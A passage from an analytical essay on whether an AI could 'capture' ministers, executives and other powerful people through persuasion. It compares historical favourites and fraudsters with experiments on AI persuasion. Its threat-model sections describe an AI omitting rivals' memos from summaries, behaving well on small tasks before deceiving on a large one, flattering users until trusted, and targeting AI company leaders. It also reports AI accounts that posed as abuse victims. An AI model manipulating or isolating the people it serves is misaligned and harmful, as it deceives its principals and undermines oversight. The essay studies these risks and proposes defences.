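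The amounts of money suggest a similar rate. Satter (2016) writes in *Fake CEO scammer is ‘seduction machine,’ director says* that Chikli "nearly stole" more than €70 million, while Grands Avocats' *Gilbert Chikli, père fondateur de « l’arnaque au président »* says that his gang diverted a little over €7 million. If both are right, he got away with about a tenth of what he tried to take, and most of that came from Accenture. The Irish Times reported that he had extorted more than €60 million from French companies, but it may have confused the amount he tried to take with the amount he got.

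### Succeeding more than once

Chikli is the only persuader among these cases who clearly succeeded with several unconnected people. There is no sign that the Aga Khan, the wine estate owner Corinne Mentzelopoulos and the Turkish businessman İnan Kıraç influenced one another, and none of them was connected to the companies he had defrauded ten years earlier. Prosecutors say he and an associate were preparing to impersonate Prince Albert of Monaco when police caught them in Ukraine in 2017.

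Chikli's record is less remarkable than it looks. A swindler who approaches 150 targets, with a 2 per cent chance of deceiving each, has a 58 per cent chance of deceiving at least three. An ordinary swindler with only a 0.2 per cent chance per target would deceive at least three in about one campaign out of 280. If a few hundred ordinary swindlers had each run a similar campaign, we should expect one of them to match Chikli by luck, and newspapers would write about him rather than the others.

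He succeeded in two separate campaigns, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But his success may be partly due to his method, which other people could evidently use too, since Grands Avocats notes that he had many imitators. He also had help. His mistress collected the bag of cash, his brother drove the getaway car, and 14 alleged accomplices stood trial over the earlier fraud.

The favourites and experts mostly captured one person or family, if they captured anyone. The Duke of Buckingham won over two kings, but they were father and son, and the son had known him for years. Baltasar de Zúñiga, Olivares's uncle, was similarly influential under Philip III and Philip IV. Trofim Lysenko kept his position under Stalin and later won the support of Nikita Khrushchev, who inherited a scientific establishment that Lysenko had helped to purge. In each case, the persuader's success with the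 first ruler gave him a large advantage with the second.

These men may still have been able to win over a stranger. Lerma spent thirteen years cultivating Philip III before the prince became king, so he had little time to try anyone else. Most favourites also had no chance to start again after they fell. Felton killed Buckingham, and no foreign king would have been eager to employ a man as notorious as Olivares. Favourites rarely repeated their success, but we can learn very little from the record about how they would have done if they could have approached fifty kings at once.

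### How the records mislead

The known cases give a distorted success rate whenever successes and failures have different chances of leaving a record. Let s be the true success rate, a the chance that a success leaves a record, and b the chance that a failure does. The success rate in the surviving records is

as / (as + b(1 − s))

Suppose 2 per cent of courtiers who try to become a ruler's favourite succeed. If half of those who succeed leave a record and only 1 in 100 of those who fail does, about half of the courtiers in the records will be successes.

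Reports of frauds on rich people may be biased in the opposite direction, because victims have a reason to keep quiet, while someone who sees through a fake minister has a good story to tell. If half of the failures and only a fifth of the successes become known, a true success rate of 2 per cent will look like 0.8 per cent. So the real rate for the Le Drian fraud was probably somewhat above 2 per cent, unless the gang also made many approaches that nobody reported.

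Both kinds of record miss the successes that victims never discover, since a minister who still believes his adviser has no reason to complain. Their absence makes capture look rarer than it is, and nobody can say by how much. Undiscovered successes are probably most common where the persuader's claims are hard to check. A reactor that produces no energy is hard to overlook for long, but a king may never learn that there was a better candidate for governor of Milan.

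Favourites also took the blame for rulers' own decisions, which makes capture look more common than it was. Borrego and colleagues quote a Spanish writer of Philip III's time who complained that the favourite Lerma was not merely the king's support but the king himself. Hilt's *Royal Favourites in Spain* begins with a warning that people who dislike a favourite invent vices for him and leave out his virtues, and it advises prudent readers to discount at least half of the wicked things said about him. Nobody has measured whether half is the right amount, but some discount is probably wise.

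The favourites' defenders had the opposite incentive, which was to describe capture as delegation. If the king had known about and approved everything, his minister had only obeyed orders, and nobody could accuse the minister without accusing the king. The accusers probably had more influence on a favourite's reputation, since they were often in power after he fell. Olivares's propaganda against Lerma is an example.

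*Images of Evil, Images of Kings* cites an older study that found that English dramatists of the period presented the royal favourite as an evil counsellor, while Spanish dramatists tried to arouse sympathy for the king and his friend. Someone who judged favourites by their literary reputation would therefore find more sinister ones in England than in Spain, even if the men had behaved the same way.

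Hindsight also biases the record, because after a disaster people look for whoever talked the leader into it, which they rarely do after a success. If Buckingham's attack on Cádiz had worked, Parliament would have been less interested in whether he had misled the king. The record therefore omits captures that happened to end well and includes too many accusations of capture after disastrous decisions.

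Hindsight also weakens the best evidence for the third condition of capture, that the decision-maker would object on learning the facts. A leader whose policy has failed has a strong motive to say his adviser deceived him. Park Geun-hye said she hadn't known her friend was profiting, and the courts didn't believe her. Objections made before the harm became public, such as İnan Kıraç's enquiries to the French ambassador, are more convincing.

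For royal courts, most of these biases make capture look too common. For frauds, they may partly cancel out.

### How long captures last

The same persuader may capture one person for an afternoon and another for twenty years. The table gives rough durations for the better cases of capture. It also includes Lerma for comparison, because his power was mostly delegated.

| Persuader and decision-maker | Approximate duration | What ended it |
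|---|---|---|
| The fake Le Drian and Corinne Mentzelopoulos | Days or weeks | She noticed his mistakes |
| Ronald Richter and Juan Perón | Four years | Physicists inspected the reactor |
| Curveball and American analysts | Four years | The CIA finally questioned him |
| Elizabeth Holmes and George Shultz | At least four years | Outsiders exposed the company |
| Rasputin and the Empress Alexandra | About ten years | Monarchists murdered him |
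| Keith Raniere and Clare Bronfman | At least 17 years | She still supported him after his conviction |
| The Duke of Lerma and Philip III | 20 years | Rivals, including his own son, turned the king against him |

The short captures depended on claims that someone could check. The fake minister's influence would have ended as soon as a victim spoke to the real one, and tests could show whether Richter's reactor produced fusion. Rasputin and Raniere relied more on personal relationships, which are harder to undermine with evidence. Alexei's mother credited Rasputin when her son recovered, and Raniere blamed someone else when he lost money.

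This pattern comes from a few cases, and we are more likely to know about the famous ones. A courtier who dominated a king for three weeks would hardly appear in the histories, so the captures of rulers we know about probably lasted longer than average.

Duration also affects how many captured decision-makers there are at any one time. If new captures happen at a steady rate, then

number captured at one time = new captures per year × average length in years

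If ten captures begin each year and each lasts two weeks, about 0.4 are under way at any moment on average. If one begins each year and lasts twenty years, the average is 20. A survey of who was under someone's control on a given day would therefore find almost none of the short captures, even though they were ten times as common.

Influence over a powerful person can do lasting damage even if it is brief, when it leads to a decision that is hard to reverse. Mentzelopoulos recognized the fraud too late to get her money back. A persuader who controlled a president for a week could get the president to sign a pardon or order an air strike. A week would not be enough to carry out something like Olivares's Union of Arms, which needed the king's support for years.

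## Whether an AI could persuade better than the most persuasive people

Superpersuasion is the ability to persuade better than the most persuasive humans. The human standard is fairly low when the targets are chosen in advance. Gilbert Chikli's gang, which impersonated the French defence minister, succeeded with about one target in fifty, and most royal favourites captured one ruler at most. An AI that could win over one minister in five would usually fail, but it would still be far more dangerous than Chikli.

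OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in 2023 that AI would be superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, as Tadepalli recounts in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). Others doubt that AI could be much more persuasive than the best humans.

### Whether the best cult leaders are near the limit

The blogger Nostalgebraist could imagine an AI becoming another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but not a "super-Hubbard" who attracted people with no interest in joining a cult. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, disagreed. A reader later quoted their exchange in a comment on *ai 92 behind the curve*, a 2024 post in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter.

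Alexander thought the burden of proof lay with anyone who believed that the most extreme case yet observed was the limit. For example, there is a lowest possible temperature, but it is far colder than the Athenian winter that Socrates might have supposed was the limit. Scientists needed careful experiments and a theory to find the actual lowest temperature.

He is right that the best persuader so far may not be the best possible one, but this doesn't tell us how much better an AI could be. A careful adult already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so no computer can beat that, but computers now play chess far better than any human. The best human persuaders fail with most people, so in principle an AI could do much better. But it is hard to tell whether they fail for lack of skill or because nothing anyone said would have worked.

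Alexander also argued that Hubbard was only the most successful person we still call a cult leader. He ranked Hitler, who joined a party of 55 members and went on to rule Germany, above Hubbard. He ranked Muhammad above both, without calling him evil or manipulative. Muhammad was a merchant who began by converting his family and ruled Arabia by the time he died.

These careers are weaker evidence of persuasive skill than they look. Hitler was already a practised speaker in 1928, when his party won 2.6 per cent of the vote. In July 1932 it won 37 per cent. He can't have become fourteen times as persuasive in four years, but the Depression had put millions of Germans out of work. Alexander replies that discontent and racism are common, yet there has been only one Hitler. This suggests circumstances alone weren't enough, but other agitators may have had similar gifts and worse timing. And the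 conservatives who helped make Hitler chancellor in 1933 did so mostly because they wrongly thought they could use him, more than because he had won them over.

Muhammad preached in Mecca for about thirteen years, and most of its leading families rejected him. He did much better in Medina, where feuding clans wanted someone to settle their disputes. After his death, his followers conquered territory from two empires that had recently fought each other for a quarter of a century.

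Both men also built movements from whoever was willing to join. Their success is better evidence of the any-target rate than of the named-target rate, and it doesn't show that either man could have captured a particular minister who had good advisers and didn't want to be converted.

### Levels of persuasion

People who argue about superpersuasion often have different abilities in mind, so it helps to separate them.

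| Level | What the persuader can do |
|---|---|
| Below human | Convince people of well-supported claims, but sell things worse than a decent salesman |
| Ordinary human | Persuade about as well as a friend who wants something, or the best salesman at a car dealership |
| Charismatic leader | Get some people to devote their lives to a cause they would not otherwise have chosen |
| Tailored mass persuasion | Do what a charismatic leader does with a great many people at once, using different arguments for each |
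| Hypnotic | Get people to do some things wildly out of character, by means that nobody understands |
| Total control | Make a listener do anything the human body can do |

Nostalgebraist accepts that an AI might be as persuasive as a charismatic leader but doubts that it could go much further. Alexander thinks a more persuasive AI is likely, but his argument doesn't require total control over people. The economist Bryan Caplan has said that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself. He is probably right, but this counts only against total or near-total control. An AI without that power might still be much more persuasive than Hubbard.

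The table also leaves out how often a persuader succeeds, which matters most for capture. Rasputin was able to capture the Empress Alexandra because she was desperate over her son's illness; he didn't need hypnotic powers. An AI that had the same effect on one ruler in five would count as a superpersuader, even if it did nothing to any of them that a human hadn't done before.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as persuasion. People sometimes count blackmail, bribery and even drugs as superpersuasion, which makes it much easier to believe in, but bribery and blackmail are not capture. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, limits persuasion to giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and treats deception as manipulation. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, includes deception, building relationships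 and inventing new ideologies. The broader meaning is more useful here because the fake defence minister could not have succeeded by giving honest reasons.

### Combining the strengths of many people

Mowshowitz finds it absurd to think that humans are close to the limit of persuasiveness. He argues in *ai 92 behind the curve* that an AI could start by imitating the best human persuaders. It could then read every signal its target gave, think for as long as it needed, rehearse the conversation against simulated people and never make an emotional mistake. Others add that most of us are probably susceptible to someone, so an AI with the talents of every good salesman, politician and cult leader might find a way to persuade almost anyone.

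How much an AI gains from this depends on whether those persuaders work on the same people. Suppose that each of twenty master persuaders could capture 2 per cent of ministers. If they could all capture the same ministers, an AI with all their talents would still capture only 2 per cent. If each could capture a different group, it could reach 40 per cent. If their successes were independent, the figure would be

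1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 per cent

These figures also assume that the AI knows which approach to use, or can keep trying. If it had one attempt and picked an approach at random, it would succeed 2 per cent of the time, the same as each of the twenty. If it kept trying, a minister who had seen through one approach would probably be more suspicious of the next.

Some advantages these favourites had would also be hard for an AI to copy. Christopher Hatton danced well, James I found Villiers beautiful, and Choi Soon-sil had been President Park Geun-hye's friend for decades. An AI could flatter as Lerma did, but it would not have his thirteen years at the prince's side unless people used the same assistant for that long.

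### Reasons to expect a ceiling

Evolution is one reason to think that humans are already close to the limit of persuasiveness. People have been persuading each other for as long as they have had language. Anyone who could talk others into sharing food or following him had an advantage, and so did anyone who was hard to fool. So people may have found most of what works, and evolved defences against much of it.

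An AI could persuade better than any human, even though evolution has shaped human persuasion for a long time. Evolution also shaped running for millions of years, and a motorbike is still faster than any runner. Human persuaders have to sleep, get bored and learn from a single lifetime. Whatever defences we have against persuasion evolved against other people, none of whom could write 300 words of relevant argument in under a second.

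A better reason for doubt is that the favourites who rose highest usually benefited from unusual circumstances, such as a prince whom others had neglected. Hardly any of them repeated their success with a stranger, though few had the chance. As with Hitler, it is hard to tell how much of their success was due to talent.

The third argument is that developers can't easily train an AI to persuade, because success is hard to measure. A chess program can play millions of games against itself, and the result of each is clear at once. A program learning to persuade needs people to practise on, and it is hard to find out whether they have really changed their minds.

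Researchers can measure small changes of opinion. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a study of 19 models, more than 700 political issues and over 76,000 participants. Extra training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 per cent. Both had more effect than making a model bigger or giving it personal information about its target. The smaller effect of personal information slightly weakens the case that AI could persuade large numbers of people by tailoring messages to each of them. Researchers think that more training of this kind is possible. Hackenburg and colleagues have published only 24 example transcripts from their experiments with debaters, partly because someone could use the full set, which records who changed their mind, to train more persuasive models.

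However, a model trained to change what people say may not get better at changing what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked people to sign real petitions and give money to charity, in experiments with 14,779 participants. The models often succeeded, but there was no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. All eight strategies designed to change behaviour did so more effectively than the best strategy for changing attitudes. Training a model to capture a ruler would be harder still, because capture can take years and the developer would have very few rulers to train it on.

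### AI against human persuaders

An online quiz with 1,242 participants was one of the earlier contests between AI and human persuaders who earned more if they succeeded. The persuaders, either people or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chatted with quiz takers and tried to steer them towards either the right answer or a wrong one. The model was more persuasive than the human persuaders in both directions, so quiz takers earned more when it steered them towards right answers and less when it steered them towards wrong ones.

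Hackenburg and colleagues gave the humans a much better chance. In their main experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the proposals, and the researchers paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Some debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at each point in their earlier conversations.

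| Human persuaders | Points they shifted opinion, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The best individual debater shifted opinion by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Among people who began by opposing the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent for the human groups.

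But the AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI's messages about as short and as slow as the debaters', its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The likely reason is that the restricted AI could make fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and people were barely more likely to suspect their partner of lying when more of the claims were false.

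This is a limited kind of superpersuasion, because the AI won by writing more. Word for word, it was no better than a coached debater, so it doesn't seem to have found a method of persuasion that humans had missed. Writing more is still an advantage, but it might shrink in a spoken conversation, since reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes. The experiment also stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared text. An adviser like Lindemann can spend a week on a memorandum, so slow typing handicaps him less.

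The results also suggest that exceptional persuaders are rare, or at least that their talent doesn't show in a short text conversation. Within each group, individual persuaders typically differed from the average by only about 0.7 points. If a few people had a gift like the one Alexander attributes to Hitler, one of the 275 might have stood out, but nobody did. Perhaps such people are exceptional only when they can speak aloud, address a crowd or work on someone for several years.

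An AI may persuade people even more easily when they know it is an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person and others that they were talking to an AI, although an AI wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people believe an AI's position is fixed, so they see no point in arguing with it.

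Other recent experiments cover more models and subjects, though some of their comparisons are less fair. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that chatbots persuaded people better than a video of a human advocate, but the video lasted a minute at most and couldn't answer questions. The chatbots never refused to argue for the side they were given. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which builds on tests of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, covers public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether those tactics work.

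### The missing effects outside the laboratory

Tadepalli finds no sign that AI has changed any elections, though one might expect it to have done so by now if it can out-argue champion debaters. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of this, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread.

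The polling is weak evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and an AI-generated advertisement isn't a conversation. Tadepalli's figures on campaign chatbots are more useful. In one campaign, only 1.7 per cent of the voters who received messages replied, and between 10 and 20 per cent of those who replied, or two or three in every thousand voters messaged, kept talking for an hour or more. The experiments avoid the problem of getting voters to engage, since their participants have agreed to talk and most stay to the end.

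Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and guesses that AI is currently between the median human and the median professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes getting people's attention. That estimate seems fair, but it is probably too low for a private conversation with someone who is already listening, like the ones a favourite has with a king.

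Laboratory studies may also underestimate how persuasive an AI without ethical limits could be. Linch describes how researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts were more persuasive than about 98 per cent of the forum's users. They also posed as whoever suited the argument, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, much as a dishonest persuader at court would have done. However, the forum's users wanted to hear opposing views, so they were not especially hard to persuade.

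### From average opinions to one guarded person

If an AI moves opinion by 13 points on average, it may have moved everyone by 13 points, or one person in five by 65 points and the rest not at all. Either result might satisfy someone who wants to win a close election, but capturing a minister requires a large shift in that particular minister's opinion.

Suppose a minister's support for a treaty is 10 out of 100, and she will sign only if a persuader raises it by 70 points, to 80. Suppose also that the shifts from one conversation follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. An AI that moves people by 13 points on average then has about a 1 in 460 chance of getting her signature, and a debater who moves them by 8 has about a 1 in 1,000 chance. The AI is more than twice as likely to succeed, but both will almost certainly fail. If the standard deviation is 15 points instead,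 the AI's chance falls to about 1 in 14,000. The average shift is therefore of very little use for predicting extreme cases unless we also know how widely people vary.

A favourite gets more than one conversation, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If the AI's effect faded at a constant rate, people kept about 83 per cent of it from one month to the next. Suppose that each new conversation had the same effect as the first one. Someone who talked to the AI once a month would eventually settle, just after each conversation, at

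12.9 / (1 − 0.83) ≈ 76 points

above where she began. That is almost certainly too high, because the AI would run out of new arguments and she would have less room left to move. But nobody knows how much too high it is, and the researchers say that future work should test repeated conversations.

A minister also hears from other people. In these experiments, nobody argued the other side and no official checked the AI's claims. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less informed participants and 5.4 among better informed ones, so knowing more about the subject seems to help a little. An adviser with a day to prepare should do better than the better informed participants, but he too would struggle with the number of claims. At ten minutes each, checking 37 claims from one 14-minute conversation would take him more than six hours.

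The experiments don't show whether an AI could outweigh a trusted friend or a chief of staff, since the persuaders were all strangers to the people they talked to. The stakes were also low. In the donation experiment, the AI was much more persuasive than professional fundraisers, but people were only deciding how much of a £1 bonus to give away. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than people who had a neutral chat, and those who talked to the fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

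No published experiment appears to have tested how well an AI can persuade serving ministers, chief executives or other powerful people who have their usual advisers around them. Even *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which calls the people receiving advice "decision-makers", recruited its 401 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Powerful people are few and busy, and tricking a real minister into a real decision would be unethical. A small study would also be hard to interpret. If an AI failed to persuade any of 50 ministers, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, three times the rate of the gang that impersonated Le Drian.

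A simulated crisis would be a more practical test. Retired ministers could write down what they intended to do, then discuss it for several days with their former staff and an AI arguing for something else. Their notes would preserve their original intentions, just as Tsar Nicholas's letter about Protopopov recorded his decision before Alexandra talked him out of it.

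## What the historical cases imply for a rare, highly persuasive AI

Nobody has tested an AI on serving ministers, so the worry about a rare but highly persuasive one depends mostly on what human persuaders have done. The argument has five premises:

1. Single persuaders have sometimes captured powerful people.
2. An AI could be at least as persuasive as they were.
3. Whatever else made those captures possible is also available to an AI.
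4. An AI could try many targets, or pick the one most open to it.
5. A captured decision-maker can do great harm before anyone reverses the decision.

If all five are true, an AI could be dangerous even if hardly anyone used it. Suppose 5,000 powerful people use an ordinary chatbot, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance of capturing each of them in a given year. On average, it would capture one every twenty years. A rare AI that only ten powerful people use, with a 1 in 20 chance of capturing each of them in a given year, would capture one every two years on average. These numbers are invented, and anyone making this argument would still have to show that such an AI could exist and that those ten people would use it.

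### The human record

A few historical cases are enough to show that powerful people can be captured. Juan Perón paid for a fusion reactor on Ronald Richter's word, the Empress Alexandra trusted Rasputin's advice on ministers as well as medicine, and George Shultz believed Elizabeth Holmes over his own grandson. Many other famous cases are weaker evidence. The Duke of Lerma mostly did work that Philip III had handed to him, the Air Ministry had already ordered attacks on German civilians' morale when Lindemann wrote his minute, and President Yoon was willing to declare martial law.

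The clearest captures mostly cost money, which is somewhat reassuring. In decisions that killed large numbers of people, such as the bombing of Germany and the invasion of Iraq, the leaders were already inclined to go ahead, and the persuader probably made a small difference at most. One reason may be that a war needs the cooperation of ministers, generals and officials, so it rarely happens unless several of them want it, whereas a president can fund a laboratory almost alone. Trofim Lysenko is a partial exception, because his methods did lasting damage and Stalin would hardly have backed them if he had known they wouldn't produce more grain.

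### Whether an AI could persuade as well

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, or at forecasting elections and other political events. They argue that some tasks involve a lot of error that no amount of skill can remove. A scandal that hasn't happened yet may decide an election, and a minister may refuse to sign a treaty for reasons that no argument could change. If trained humans are already close to the limit, a more capable machine could do only slightly better.

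Narayanan and Kapoor also object that participants in AI persuasion experiments are asked to give up very little. This objection still applies to the 2026 experiments with champion debaters and professional fundraisers.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting is easier to check. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 blog post, describes a Metaculus forecasting tournament in which humans took the first two places and an AI came third. It suggests that the best humans and the best AI systems are now too close to tell apart, and that the next two years will be a good test. If AI forecasters level off near the best humans, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about persuasion as well. If they far surpass them, we should worry that AI will do the same in other skills. This is reasonable, but a developer can train a forecaster on thousands of questions with known answers, whereas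 persuasion is much harder to practise.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues more broadly that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that today's claims about its limits won't matter. That added capability would be decisive if persuaders mostly fail for lack of skill, but it would help much less if they fail because the listener has good advisers and doesn't want what they are offering.

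But an AI could capture someone without being more persuasive than every human. Matching the success rate of Gilbert Chikli's gang could be enough. The gang deceived about one target in fifty with a mask, a blurry video link and a badly spelled letter.

### What helped the human persuaders

Most successful persuaders also had help from their circumstances. An AI would share some of these advantages and lack others.

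| Advantage | Human persuaders | An AI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Lerma courted the prince for 13 years | Immediate, once someone chooses to use it |
| Time together | Favourites lived alongside their rulers | Available at any hour for as long as the user likes |
| Credentials | Lindemann was an Oxford physicist, and Madoff had chaired Nasdaq | Can build up a real record of good work |
| Social proof | Holmes had famous directors, and Madoff had satisfied clients | Strong for a popular system, weaker for a rare one |
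| Dependence | Alexandra relied on Rasputin for her son's health | Grows as the AI does more of the user's reading and writing |
| Ability to reward | Lerma gave gifts, and Madoff reported steady profits | Useful work, praise and company, but no money or titles of its own |
| Isolation from rivals | Lerma moved the court, and the fake minister demanded secrecy | Can filter what the user reads, but can't send anyone away |

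An AI's clearest advantage is probably time. A prime minister who talks to an assistant for 20 minutes a day spends about 120 hours a year with it, more than 500 times the length of one conversation in the debating experiments. Few of her ministers get that much time alone with her. If the assistant stores those conversations, it also has a record of which arguments changed her mind. But she usually decides when a conversation starts and ends. A favourite could walk into the king's bedroom with bad news about a rival, whereas an assistant that only answers questions can't raise a subject unprompted. One that manages her diary and sends her alerts comes closer.

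An AI can also earn trust by being good at its job. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations won't give a system consequential decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. This protects well against incompetence, since an assistant that gets one small task in ten wrong has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of completing a hundred without a mistake. But it can't catch an assistant that does every small task well and then misleads its user about a large one, because until then its record is identical to an honest assistant's. Lerma was agreeable company for thirteen years before he had any power, and until 2008 Madoff paid clients who asked for their money back.

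Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after releasing a system. They point out that developers can examine the inside of an AI, which would have been very useful with Lerma. But the methods are still imperfect, and a leader would have to rely on someone else to use them.

A good record in one field can also win trust in another, where it is only weak evidence of good judgment. Alexandra believed Rasputin about ministers because she thought he had saved her son. A president whose AI has correctly predicted three elections might trust its view of a general's loyalty, although it has no record of judging generals.

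People may also be slower to suspect an AI of having interests of its own. Anyone at court could see that Lerma had estates near Valladolid and wonder if that was why he wanted the king to move there. An AI has no property to prompt that kind of question. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* suggests that people who would accuse a human forecaster of political bias may be somewhat less likely to accuse an AI of it. But the company that trained the AI has interests, and so does anyone who has secretly tampered with it.

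A rare AI lacks the social proof that millions of users would give a leader, but its exclusivity may partly make up for that. Madoff and Holmes made their investments more attractive by offering them to only a few people, who asked fewer questions for fear of losing their place. A leader with early access to the best AI in the world might feel equally fortunate and be just as reluctant to complain.

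Dependence may be the most dangerous of these advantages. A minister can't read everything that reaches her office, so someone has to summarise it. Suppose an AI takes over the summaries and she reassigns the officials who used to write them. If she begins to doubt the AI two years later, nobody in her office will still be reading the original papers. She could ask to approve each of its decisions herself, but Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people in this position often become a rubber stamp.

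Lacking money and titles should not seriously handicap an AI, because they mainly help with bribery, which isn't capture. An AI can still offer praise and companionship. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* cites people with so-called AI psychosis, some of whom have ruined their lives for a chatbot and gained only the delusion of being important. The paper acknowledges that these people are probably more mentally ill than average. A minister is also more likely than most of them to have colleagues who would notice a change in her behaviour.

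### Rivals with their own AI

Lerma could move the king to another city, but an AI would have to persuade the leader to get rid of her chief of staff. It might achieve a similar result by leaving the chief of staff's memo out of the morning summary, like the duke in the invented case who burned the king's letters. A fairly easy defence is to follow a computer security rule that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, which is to give each system only the access it needs for its task. An assistant that drafts speeches, for example, doesn't need to sort the leader's post.

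The chief of staff may also have an AI. An official could spend most of a day checking the claims a persuasive AI makes in one short conversation, but another AI might check them in minutes. That would remove much of the advantage the persuasive AI gained from making so many claims. The checking AI wouldn't have to be as persuasive, because exposing a false claim often takes less skill than making people believe it.

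If everyone had equally good AI, persuasive power might be spread more evenly than it is now. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, quotes the debating researchers' suggestion that cheap, persuasive AI could help small charities and public defenders compete with richer opponents. The researchers also warn that it could strengthen people who are already powerful. The second outcome is more likely if the AI is rare, because the leader's critics then have to use something worse.

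A second AI would also help less if it came from the same developer and made the same mistakes, and it couldn't check a conversation that the leader never showed anyone. But an AI is easier to investigate than Lerma, who rarely wrote anything down, because conversations with an AI usually leave a transcript. An inspector who obtained the transcript could see exactly what the AI told a president, though the president or the company might refuse to hand it over.

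### Whether leaders would use it

An AI can only capture someone who listens to it, either directly or through an aide. Some leaders already consult AI. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, acknowledged in 2025 that he used ChatGPT in his work. Some people responded that they "didn't vote for ChatGPT", according to an opinion piece in the Washington Times (2025). OpenAI was also offering ChatGPT to American federal agencies for $1, according to the same piece. House Democrats have since asked President Trump whether he takes advice from Grok. These examples suggest that a popular AI wouldn't need thirteen years to get access to a leader, though they don't show that an AI has settled a leader's decision.

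People also don't always follow the advice they ask for. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* is by someone whose movement was spending heavily to get the United States and China to sign a particular kind of treaty to slow down AI. He asked two AI forecasters how likely this was, and they answered 1 per cent and 2.2 per cent. He carried on supporting the effort, and admitted that it looked bad to reject the forecasters the first time they seriously challenged him. People with strong views may often treat AI this way. An AI could avoid being ignored by agreeing with its user until she trusted it, as Antonio de Guevara advised courtiers to do with a prince.

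The first powerful users of a rare AI would probably be the people who run the company that built it. Mills (2026) writes in the Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that leading companies are developing models that some of their employees consider too powerful ever to release. If a company keeps such a model for its own staff, few people will use it, but they may include executives who control billions of dollars and decide how to build the next model.

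*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes the heads of AI companies as the most obvious first targets. They tend to expect AI to turn out well, and like most people they are biased in favour of things they helped to create. Their companies' products talk to hundreds of millions of people and write software that runs almost everywhere, so capturing one executive could give an AI great influence.

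These executives know more than almost anyone about how AI can mislead people, and they employ staff to look for it. This should help protect them, but it may not be enough. The mathematicians at Renaissance Technologies saw that Madoff's trading didn't make sense and still left some of their money with him.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but disputes that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Adoption has been fast inside the companies that build AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 90 per cent of the company's code by September.

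### Delegation to AI, and when it becomes capture

Some people in the industry expect leaders to do much more than ask AI for advice. Mills reported on 25 November 2026 that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and that in many cases it should. She also cited the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that society would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

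Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), a Newsweek article, reports that he distinguished between AI governing society and AI carrying out a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency. The Straits Times noted that he didn't address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

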